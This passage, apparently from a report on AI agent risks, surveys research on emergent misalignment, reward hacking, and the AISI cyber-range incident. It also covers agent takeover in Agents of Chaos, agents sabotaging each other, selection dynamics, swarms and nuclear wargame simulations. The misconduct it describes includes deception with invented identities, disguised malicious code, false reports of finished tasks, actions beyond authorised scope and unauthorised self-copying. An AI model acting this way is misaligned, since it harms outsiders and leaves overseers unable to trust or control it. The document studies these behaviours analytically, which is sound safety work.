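Experiments on emergent misalignment give stronger evidence that examples can change a model's general character. Emergent misalignment is broad misconduct that develops after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code without warning the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of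 its answers were misaligned, and some said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

The effect depended on the apparent purpose of the code. In another version, the users asked for insecure code for a computer security class and the assistant gave the same answers, but training on these examples did not make the model broadly misaligned. The model trained on the original examples had apparently learned something about what kind of assistant would secretly give users unsafe code, not just how to write such code.

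OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) identified a pattern of internal activity that became stronger in models with emergent misalignment. In the original training text, the same pattern was strongest for quotations from morally questionable characters. This suggests that narrow training can bring out a character the model learned from human writing. Training a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples was enough to return it to normal.

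Learning to cheat during reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks where those methods worked. After learning to cheat, the model also misbehaved in other situations. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks largely prevented the other misbehavior, although the model still cheated.

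A model trained to bargain hard could plausibly generalize in the same way, from deceiving simulated suppliers to deceiving its principal. Anthropic's finding that business training contributed to dishonesty is consistent with this, but the model may just have repeated a profitable trick in a similar setting. The experiments also don't show that models with emergent misalignment are spiteful, since a model can give hostile answers or commit sabotage without sacrificing anything.

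### Pressing a task too hard

An agent may also do harm while pursuing exactly the task its principal gave it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where agents practise hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet that targeted real people or organisations.

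Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so the total overstates the number of separate incidents.

In the most serious case, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless and considered returning under another name. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

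The invented identities were deceptive, but the agent was probably not malicious. According to AISI, it was trying to solve the cyber range and deceived people only to do that. If it had already found the solution, it would have had no obvious reason to contact the maintainer.

AISI thinks the difficulty of the task contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond its intended scope. Other agents also went beyond their scope, even though they had the information needed to solve the task properly. AISI had given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and not told them to leave outsiders alone. The test therefore doesn't show how often agents would do this in ordinary use. AISI can't be sure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

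Researchers disagree about how to interpret the incident. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who sees a version of an old problem in which AI systems find unexpected shortcuts to their assigned goals. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says. She is more worried about people who deliberately equip agents to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, emphasises that agents from several developers keep choosing unauthorised routes, even though the developers have strong financial reasons to prevent this.

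Mitchell is right that the setup made trouble likely, but "it hacks" doesn't fully describe an agent that rewrites its own messages after someone objects. The runs with an authorised solution available also support Hobbhahn's view that flawed tasks are only part of the explanation.

Anthropic found a similar problem in four other cybersecurity tests, where Claude agents gained access to real outside systems. The agents were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic (2026) attributes the agents' conduct to recklessness and biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way lets the task continue. It found no sign that the agents had goals beyond their assigned exercises.

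Anthropic studied the bias by restarting Mythos 5 from various points in one of these incidents and changing the evidence it saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions barely changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

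In another case, Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. In a separate test, more alignment training also reduced biased reasoning. These results suggest that developers can make this kind of misconduct less common, although the 30% rate shows that they had not eliminated it.

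The problem is much rarer in everyday work. When Anthropic monitored its own use of Opus 5, it found attempts to get around restrictions or access a service improperly in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. These attempts were also made in service of the user's task. But at that rate, agents that produce ten million responses a day could still make up to a thousand such attempts.

### Takeover by outsiders

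An agent with a harmless principal and a harmless task can still do damage if it obeys someone else. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents of Chaos* by inviting twenty AI researchers to interact with a group of agents for two weeks and try to break them.

The six agents used OpenClaw, open-source software that gives a language model persistent memory, scheduled tasks and access to messaging services. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had a human owner and its own virtual machine, and could run commands and edit its own instructions. The agents also used email and shared chat servers, where people other than their owners could message them, so the researchers could test how the agents treated a stranger's requests.

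They identified at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and sometimes accepted a false identity. In some cases a stranger gained partial control of the system. Unsafe practices also passed from one agent to another.

In one case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a fictional password secret from Ash's owner. Ash agreed, but then revealed that a secret existed. The researcher asked it to delete the email containing the password, but Ash had no tool to do this. After further pressure, Ash suggested the drastic step of resetting its email account. The researcher approved this twice, and Ash reset the account and lost access to its mail, without properly checking whether the reset had deleted the secret.

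Ash gave a stranger's request too much weight and its owner's interests too little. It was not acting for its own benefit or trying to hurt its owner. Shapira and colleagues describe a broader weakness, in which agents misjudge who has authority over them and what response would be proportionate. Several agents also reported finishing tasks they had not finished, so an owner who relied on their reports might not notice that anything was wrong.

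The study was designed to find out what could go wrong, not how often it would. Its setup also ignored OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent. But most useful agents have to read text written by strangers, such as emails, web pages or proposed code changes. Those strangers may include other agents. In the AISI incident, agents tried to plant hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools.

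Newer models don't always resist takeover better than their predecessors. Opus 4.8 was somewhat more vulnerable to planted instructions than Opus 4.7, although Anthropic's additional safeguards closed the gap in practice. Opus 5 improved considerably.

### What alignment with the principal would change

If a developer could make an agent do what its principal really wants, including respecting unwritten limits, this would remove some of these routes to misconduct but not others.

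| Route | Does it require a goal the principal rejects? | Would closer alignment with the principal prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful orders | No | No |
| Competitive training | Not if the principal only wants to win | Only if the principal objects to the methods |
| Rewards for individual credit | Usually, since credit replaces the team's result | Yes |
| Training to serve a team | No, misplaced deference is enough | Mostly |
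| Narrow bad training that generalises | Usually | Yes |
| Pressing a task too hard | No, ignoring limits is enough | Mostly |
| Takeover by an outsider | No | Only if the agent can tell who its principal is |

Closer alignment would help most when the principal is among the victims or would strongly object to the agent's methods. AISI didn't want its agents to deceive a software maintainer, and an agent that understood and cared about this would have reported that it was stuck. Closer alignment would also help with a model that sabotages its principal's code after learning to cheat.

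Alignment with a principal protects outsiders much less when the principal gains from their losses. A vending-machine owner might welcome a profitable cartel, and GTG-1002 would have wanted its agents to be more loyal. Preventing these harms requires an agent that gives some weight to the people it affects, or someone with the power to overrule the principal. Developers have some of this power, because they are often among an agent's principals and can train it to refuse a user's order. They mostly lose this power once a user can download and retrain the model.

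Making an agent more loyal to its owner can help prevent a takeover or make one easier. A more loyal Ash might have refused to sacrifice its owner's email account to protect a stranger's secret. But it might also have obeyed the stranger more readily if the stranger had successfully posed as the owner. Agents also need a reliable way to check who is giving them orders, such as a password or cryptographic signature.

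Principals also want agents that other agents can't exploit, and this can conflict with honesty towards outsiders. Opus 4.8 lied less than Opus 4.7 but lost money to scammers. Anthropic is trying to develop training that restores the business skills without the dishonesty. Until it succeeds, some principals may prefer Opus 4.7.

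## Selection for and against uncooperative agents

A principal who goes back to Opus 4.7 because it bargains harder slightly changes the population of agents that everyone else meets. So does a company that copies a rival's successful prompt, or a developer who trains a new model on what worked for the old one. None of them needs to intend this. Whether such choices make agents in general more or less cooperative depends on which kind of agent does better, and this often depends on how common each kind already is.

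### The replicator equation

The replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker published in 1978, describes how a population changes when successful strategies multiply. If *x*ᵢ is the share of agents that use strategy *i*, *f*ᵢ is their average payoff and *F* is the average payoff of the whole population, then the share changes at the rate

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *F*).

A strategy spreads if its payoff is above the average and becomes less common if its payoff is below it. While a strategy is rare, its share of the population changes slowly because there are few agents to copy it from. An agent's payoff depends on which other agents it meets.

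The equation assumes a very large population that mixes at random. It also has no way for new strategies to arise, so it can only show which existing ones will spread.

### Tit-for-tat among defectors

Suppose some agents play tit-for-tat and the rest always defect. The payoffs are the usual ones, and δ = 0.9, so a match lasts ten rounds on average. The table gives the average total payoff per match.

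| | Against a reciprocator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Reciprocator earns** | 30 | 9 |
| **Defector earns** | 14 | 10 |

A defector exploits a reciprocator once, for 5 points, and then gets 1 point in each of the nine remaining rounds. A reciprocator earns 1 point less than a defector would when its opponent is a defector, and 16 points more when its opponent is a reciprocator. If reciprocators make up a share *x* of the population, they do better on average when 16*x* > 1 − *x*, or *x* > 1/17 (about 6%).

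At δ = 0.6, a match lasts only two and a half rounds on average. A reciprocator still scores 1 point less than a defector when matched with a defector, but now scores only 1 point more when matched with a reciprocator (7.5 instead of 6.5), so reciprocators do better overall only if they make up more than half the population. In general, their share must be above (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1).

| δ | Average rounds | Share of reciprocators needed |
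|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.9% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 14.3% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 or less | 2 or fewer | impossible |

Reciprocators eventually take over above the threshold, and defectors do below it. Two markets with the same rules and kinds of agents can therefore end up in opposite states if they start on different sides of the threshold.

An agent that buys one item and never returns belongs in the last row, where defectors increase their share whatever the mix of strategies. Agents that meet often but cannot recognise each other belong there too, because tit-for-tat then treats every partner as a stranger and cooperates. The newer models that Tewolde and colleagues tested already defected almost every time in single-round games, so a market of brief, anonymous deals might well start on the side of the line where defectors increase.

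Reciprocators can start from much smaller numbers if they tend to meet each other, as Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton pointed out in 1981. At δ = 0.9, the defectors around a tiny group of reciprocators earn about 10 per match, because they almost always meet other defectors. If a fraction *p* of the group's matches are internal, its members earn 30*p* + 9(1 − *p*), which is more than 10 once *p* exceeds 1/21. At δ = 0.6 the threshold is 1/6, so a company whose agents do more than a sixth of their business with each other could establish reciprocity in a market where reciprocators would need a majority under random mixing.

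Reciprocity can also decline after it has become established. When no defectors remain, an agent that always cooperates scores the same as one that plays tit-for-tat, so unconditional cooperators can become common by chance. A defector that then appears scores 50 against each unconditional cooperator in a ten-round match, while cooperators score 30 against each other.

### Evolving populations of language models

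Experiments can test whether language models write strategies that survive this kind of competition. In an early experiment, Vallinder and Hughes (2024, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*) had 12 copies of a model play a donation game. Each agent started with 10 units. In every round, half the agents could give some of their units to a partner, who received double the amount. No two agents met twice, but a donor could see what its partner had last given, and what that partner's previous partner had given before that, up to three steps back.

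After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived, and six new ones read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each model had five runs of ten generations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents generally became more generous, while GPT-4o agents became less so in every run. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved in several runs and then fell sharply. By the last generation, one typical Claude strategy opened with a donation of 62% and one typical GPT-4o strategy with 6%.

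Two of the five Claude runs failed to develop cooperation. Their first generations donated 44% and 47% on average, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the successful runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group is bound to defect if its initial donations fall below some threshold. A threshold would fit the theory, but with only five runs, there is a one-in-ten chance that the two groups with the lowest initial donations would be the two that failed even if initial donations had no effect.

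It's also unclear how much of the change came from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Each rewrite may have made Claude's strategies a little more generous and GPT-4o's a little less, which would have changed the population even if survival had been random.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tested newer models in the prisoner's dilemma. Each model wrote 25 strategies for each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral) and turned them into programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds. The study then simulated populations of 12 agents with a Moran process, a standard model of selection in small populations. At each step, one agent is copied and the copy replaces a random agent. Agents with higher payoffs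 are more likely to be copied. A run ends when all 12 agents have the same attitude.

The table shows how many of 500 runs ended with only aggressive agents when the models received a plain description of the game. Each population started with either four agents of each kind or eight aggressive agents and two of each of the other kinds. In the runs with errors, each move had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite.

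| Model | Equal start | Equal start, errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| Expected without selection | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Without errors, cooperative agents earned higher payoffs, so selection worked strongly against aggressive agents, even when they began with a two-thirds majority. GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative programs averaged 3 points a round with each other but cooperated with aggressive programs less than 3% of the time, which left the aggressive programs with about 1.08. Errors removed much of this advantage, presumably because they set off retaliation between programs that would otherwise have cooperated.

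The instructions given to a model seem to matter at least as much as the company behind it, although Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the company matters most. From an equal start, Claude's aggressive strategies took over in 23% of runs when it first criticised and revised its strategies, compared with 2% when it did not. When the prompt disguised the game as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation, Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive strategies won 77% of runs in the hardest condition. The expected share without selection was 67%, so aggression was an advantage there.

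Matches of 1,000 rounds also give reciprocity almost ideal conditions, so these results are weak evidence about short interactions. According to Zúñiga Bolívar's summary, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran evolutionary tournaments between GPT, Gemini and Claude models, varying the chance that a match would end. They too found Gemini aggressive and OpenAI's models cooperative.

Larger groups look less promising. Willis and colleagues simulated 2,000 generations of users who choose a model, tell it to be selfish or group-minded, and then imitate more successful peers. Zúñiga Bolívar reports that newer models made collective outcomes worse in that study, and leaves open whether the cause is the size of the population or the way strategies spread. Another likely reason is that it is hard to punish only the free-riders in a large group.

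### Does competition favour selfish AI?

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would make the most influential AI agents selfish, meaning that they spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. He applies three conditions from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin that are together enough for some form of selection: AI agents vary, later agents retain features of earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. He then argues that selection will favor selfish agents, because an agent willing to break a rule when nobody is looking has more options than one that never breaks it.

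Of the conditions for selection, variation is the easiest to doubt, because copies of one model differ little and selection cannot act on agents that all behave identically. But *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) found that differences in the prompt alone can provide enough variation. In the experiment, 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 received slightly different system prompts and worked on arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. Every agent began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market, each wrong answer incurred a fine of 500. In the other, there was no fine for mistakes, but each token of output cost 1 unit. When an agent went bankrupt, it was replaced by a new one whose prompt was a reworded version of the prompt used by one of the five most profitable agents.

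| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The agents never learned the payment rules or how well they were doing, so they could not have been scheming. Random replacement also seemed to raise accuracy, though not by a statistically significant amount over ten runs, so rewording may have helped a little in the market with fines. It can't explain why accuracy collapsed in the other market. Prompts there evolved into instructions such as "You are a silent calculator", and agents that showed no working made more mistakes.

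Retention was strong in this experiment. In eight of the ten runs with charges for tokens, all the final agents descended from a single founder. Boudry and Friederich object in *The Selfish Machine* that real AI systems inherit less neatly, because companies borrow ideas from each other and sometimes redesign a system from scratch. Borrowing makes descent harder to trace, but it also helps a successful trait spread. Redesign is a better objection, since Anthropic removed most of Opus 4.7's misconduct in one step by leaving out some of its training, though some of the misconduct returned in Fable 5.

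The main dispute is whether selfish agents spread faster. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks starts from a broad definition of natural selection, which includes dog breeding, but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection in the wild. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by not letting aggressive ones reproduce. People likewise decide which AI systems to develop, release and buy, and they will usually prefer systems that serve them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive, so the danger is flattery rather than domination.

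Boudry and Friederich also note that competition has not made flying more dangerous. Airlines compete on safety, and Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. But passengers care about safety because they are on the plane. The people who suffer from an AI agent's lies are often its user's suppliers, rivals or customers, who have no say in which agent the user buys. Boudry and Friederich accept that people also breed fighting dogs and that armies may want lethal AI. Their argument therefore gives much more reason to expect selection against agents that turn on their users than against agents that exploit outsiders on their users' behalf.

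Buyers also can't select for qualities they don't check. In Pilgrim and colleagues' second market, wrong answers earned as much as right ones, and accuracy collapsed even though nothing rewarded inaccuracy directly. Most real customers would notice a calculator that is wrong nine times out of ten, but they might not notice bad legal research. Pilgrim and colleagues also describe a bidding contest by Ying and colleagues (2026) in which agents rewrote their own instructions, came to misrepresent their abilities, and won more contracts by doing so. Those agents changed individually, without selection between them, but a buyer who then copied the winners would spread the deception.

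The amount of checking needed depends on how much agents gain from misconduct. Suppose deceptive agents earn 20% more than honest ones and therefore multiply 1.2 times as fast. Developers and customers can make deceptive agents rarer by removing more than a sixth of them in each generation, since 1.2 × 5/6 = 1. If they remove fewer, deceptive agents spread even though everyone involved would prefer honest ones.

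Rare failures are the hardest to remove. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that breeding can go wrong even under full human control, because people will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour. If an agent does something disastrous on average once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has less than a 10% chance of revealing it, but a million tasks in use would produce about ten disasters.

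An agent that understands how people select it might also hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this is circular, since the agent would already have to be selfish. Their reply is fair if deception requires a plan. But screening that removes only the agents caught lying leaves both honest agents and undetected liars, whatever their motives, and the liars' share then depends on how much they gain from lying.

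Selection can also favour cooperation, as the threshold for tit-for-tat shows. Hendrycks accepts that reciprocity may develop among AI agents but doubts that it will protect people, who may eventually have little to offer in return. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a case in which people have something to offer because they can restore AI systems. Selection then favours a mixture of aligned and self-directed behaviour as a hedge against risk, provided that AI systems depend on being restored and people can identify the aligned ones accurately enough. Below a minimum accuracy, selection favours no alignment.

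Both sides agree that the danger would be serious if AI systems reproduced outside human control. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry contends that this is further away than Müller and colleagues suggest. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) likewise expects people to decide, at least initially, which systems get computing resources. Müller and colleagues respond that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting security weaknesses. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities. Blind selection would also require the copies to vary and compete over many generations. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to assess whether a deployed system meets all these conditions.

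### Do swarms become more ambitious?

In August 2026, Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, made the narrower argument that rogue swarms like the one that attacked Hugging Face will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents they grow from, and will therefore be more dangerous. The reasoning has three parts and loosely follows a post by Hu and Mallen.

One selection effect arises when swarms form. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more computing power, intelligence and access than one with a modest goal, so it is more likely to get stuck and look for help. As agents become more capable, they will rarely need help with ordinary tasks, so those still looking for it will mostly have ambitious goals.

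For illustration, suppose that 100 of 10,000 agents have ambitious goals. Half of them seek help, as do 5% of the other 9,900, so ambitious agents make up 50 of the 545 that seek help, or 9%. If better models reduce the 5% to 0.5%, ambitious agents make up about half of those seeking help, but their number is still 50, and the total has fallen from 545 to about 100. Greater ability would therefore make the typical swarm more ambitious but swarms rarer, unless it also gave more agents ambitious goals or made them better at recruiting.

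As Anderson notes, the OpenAI agents mostly looked for others after getting stuck. However, they got stuck on the test's unsolved tasks, and their goal was only to pass. As long as people give agents impossible tasks, some swarms will form around ordinary goals.

Anderson calls the second part, drift, more speculative. If agents in a swarm sometimes pick up new goals, those with ambitious goals have more reason to seek influence over other agents, so ambitious goals should spread. Anderson concedes that the OpenAI swarm did not drift and stayed focused on getting the answers to its test. But it had less than a week to do so, so this is only weak evidence against drift over longer periods.

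It is also unclear whether ambitious goals spread more easily after accounting for how often agents try to spread them. If an ambitious agent tries to recruit others three times as often but each attempt is only a quarter as likely to succeed, its goal spreads at three quarters of the normal rate. Agents may well be more willing to adopt a goal that helps with their existing task, as most of those that joined the attack on Hugging Face did.

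The third part is selection. When monitoring or accidents destroy some swarms, the most persistent and best hidden ones survive. Anderson's inference that the survivors will also be more ambitious is doubtful. The OpenAI agents that rebuilt their deleted message board were persistent, but their goal stayed modest. Ambitious swarms also need more computing power and access, which may make them easier to notice, so good monitoring could remove them first.

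Selection could also act across generations of models. Some OpenAI models interacted with the swarm during training, and accounts of the incident will almost certainly end up in future training data. Anderson doesn't expect this to have a large effect, but thinks repeated incidents could gradually strengthen models' tendency to form swarms.

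## Escalation between agents with incompatible tasks

Selection may take many generations to make a population of agents more aggressive, but agents that aren't trying to harm each other can be in open conflict within hours. A single mistake can start the conflict if each side responds in kind to the other's last move, and incompatible instructions can also start it.

### Feuds from misread moves

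Suppose two agents play tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each occasionally misreads the other's move. At first both cooperate and get 3 points a round. Then A mistakes B's cooperation for defection and defects in the next round. B responds to this real defection by defecting one round later, but by then A has returned to cooperating. The two now take turns defecting, so each alternates between 5 and 0 points, an average of 2.5 a round.

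The feud lasts until the next misreading. If an agent mistakes a defection for cooperation, the feud ends. If an agent mistakes cooperation for a defection, both defect and get 1 point a round until somebody errs again. Over the long run the pair spends a quarter of its time cooperating, half of it feuding and a quarter in mutual defection, so the average payoff is

0.25 × 3 + 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.25.

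The error rate doesn't appear in this sum. If each agent misreads 1% of moves, one of them errs about every 50 rounds, so spells of peace and feuds both last about 50 rounds. Making errors rarer only makes both last longer. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that any error rate, however low, drastically worsens tit-for-tat's performance. *Another side of Tit For Tat* (Glynatsi, 2017) tested this by simulation and found that two tit-for-tat players with errors score no better than tit-for-tat does against an opponent that moves at random.

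Molander's remedy is to forgive some defections unconditionally. With the payoffs used here, a patient partner gains 2 points by defecting once and loses 3 if the other side retaliates. The partner therefore gains nothing by exploiting a forgiving agent that retaliates at least two thirds of the time. Two agents that each forgive a third of defections average about 2.98 points if they misread 1% of moves, and 2.84 if they misread 10%.

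Forgiveness does hurt an agent whose partner always defects. The partner gets about 2.33 points a round and the forgiving agent 0.67, whereas tit-for-tat would hold both to about 1. Predictable forgiveness is riskier. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) discusses tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. An opponent that defects every other round averages 4 points a round against it and is never punished.

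Another remedy is contrition, in which an agent that defected by mistake accepts the retaliation without hitting back. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that contrition restores cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation, and works better than generosity once other players have adapted to errors. But they studied errors in carrying out a choice. An agent that defects because it misread its partner doesn't know it made a mistake, so it has no reason to accept the retaliation.

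### One program, three languages

In Anthropic's migration experiment, the agents had a real task instead of a payoff table. Three copies of a Claude model unknowingly worked on rewriting the same program in different languages. Each copy had its own virtual machine, and the original Python program ran on a fourth. The researchers watched for four hours and ran 120 episodes with each model. They based the experiment on something they had seen in real deployments.

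An agent in this position sees its work disappear and has to guess why. Agents running on every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. The others were in fact undoing their work, but only because they were following their own instructions.

The agents then began to sabotage each other, more aggressively as the episodes went on. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that kept killing rivals' processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. By then the suspicion of hostility had become accurate, at least about the agents' behaviour. The disguises could also have led an agent to retaliate against the wrong rival.

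Forgiveness alone would not have solved the problem, because only one language could be chosen. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents can get 3 points each once they stop fighting. Here, clearing up the misunderstanding would end the feud, but the agents would still have to negotiate, and at least two of them would have to give way.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended.

| Outcome | What happened |
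|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out, for example by revoking their access |
| Passivity | All but one agent gave up and refused to take part |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a resolution |
| Not settled | The conflict continued |

Anthropic attributes the many lockouts and unsettled conflicts among Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents to a recurring failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled their conflicts within two hours, and Mythos 5 had a 98% truce rate.

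In many of the successful episodes, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. They left apologies in files and in the notes attached to code changes, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon," referring to a hidden background program. This is close to what Wu and Axelrod call contrition, and it was possible because the agent knew what it had done.

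The 98% truce rate overstates how peacefully Mythos 5 behaved, because it includes episodes in which one agent locked the others out before restoring their access and negotiating. On a company's live system, the lockout might have done damage before the truce. Each agent also faced copies of itself, so the experiment doesn't show how Mythos 5 would fare against a rival like Opus 4.6, which may never stop fighting. An agent that dismantles its defences too early could lose badly to such a rival.

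### Does a truce serve the principals?

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to compare how well the program performed in each language and let the winner take over the codebase. In the case Anthropic describes, the Rust agent won, and the Go and TypeScript agents conceded gracefully and stopped following their users' instructions.

A contest is usually better for the users than an endless feud. Suppose each user values the program at 10 in the language they asked for, at 4 in another language, and at 0 if the agents keep wrecking it. A fair three-way contest is worth 6 to each user on average, and even the losers get 4. But a user who needs TypeScript because the rest of the company's software uses it might value a Rust version at 0, and would gain nothing from a contest that Rust won.

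The users also had no say in the test. They had asked for particular languages, and Anthropic doesn't mention any instruction that the fastest version should win. The Rust agent expected, with reason, to win on performance and looked for measures that would seem neutral, reminding itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Its rivals agreed to the test. Whoever proposes the test can exploit an agent that readily agrees to settle disputes this way, much as others can exploit a forgiving player.

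Standing down and asking a human seems better for the users in most cases. A person can find out that one of the three requests was a mistake, or pay for two versions, and the agents can do neither. Asking takes time, but the delay would do little harm here if the old Python version could stay in service. A contest makes more sense when nobody is available and waiting would do real harm. Even then, the losing agents should tell their users what they gave up, because a user who hears only that the conflict is over may assume the job is done.

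### Simulated military crises

Researchers have also studied escalation by having language models play national leaders. These simulations are very different from a coding agent's work, but they show how models respond to each other's aggression when they have harsher options.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024), an early study, had eight copies of the same model each run a fictional nation for 14 simulated days. The agents chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear strikes. All five models tested escalated at first, even when the scenario began without a conflict, and none de-escalated significantly later. Military strength rose steadily in every condition. GPT-3.5, one of the most escalatory models, once justified a full nuclear attack as necessary to neutralise a rival's new nuclear weapons.

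Those models are now old, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites similar results by Xu and colleagues (2025) for 12 later models, including the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. Reasoning before acting was evidently not enough to prevent escalation.

Instructions can greatly affect how much agents escalate. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the 2024 wargame with a small open model, Mistral-7B. Asking each agent to write privately about de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57%. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are, cut it by up to 48%. Lower randomness directly makes extreme choices rarer, and fewer stray acts of aggression may also have given the other nations less to retaliate against. Elbaum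 and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their study gives only limited support for that conclusion, because it tested one small model with ten runs per condition. Escalation also still rose over the 14 days, and nobody measured whether the calmer nations met their goals.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a simulation much closer to the theory of misread moves. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Occasionally the simulation replaced a side's action with a more aggressive one, and only that side knew it was an accident. These accidents happened in 86% of the games.

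In most of the examples Payne quotes, the models planned to exploit the impression an accident had made rather than only repair it. One Claude agent thought its accident might "provide cover" for deliberate nuclear posturing. Accidents also turned two limited choices by GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war, which the model never chose itself.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. Models sometimes reduced their level of violence, but none chose any of the eight concession options, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender.

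Deadlines made GPT-5.2 much more dangerous. Without one, it was restrained and lost every game against the other models. With one, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won 75% of its games, partly because opponents had learned to expect restraint. (The deadlines came with different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole change.)

These games pushed the players towards conflict. They had winners and losers, and in some scenarios a leader was told that the opportunity might never return. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for a single recommendation in each of 76 escalation scenarios, with no opponent to respond. Each model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of its answers, but recommended nuclear use itself in less than 2%.

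Repetition explains some of the gap between 2% and 95%. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with about 31 decisions between the two sides. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in the models and scenarios, and from each side's reactions to the other.

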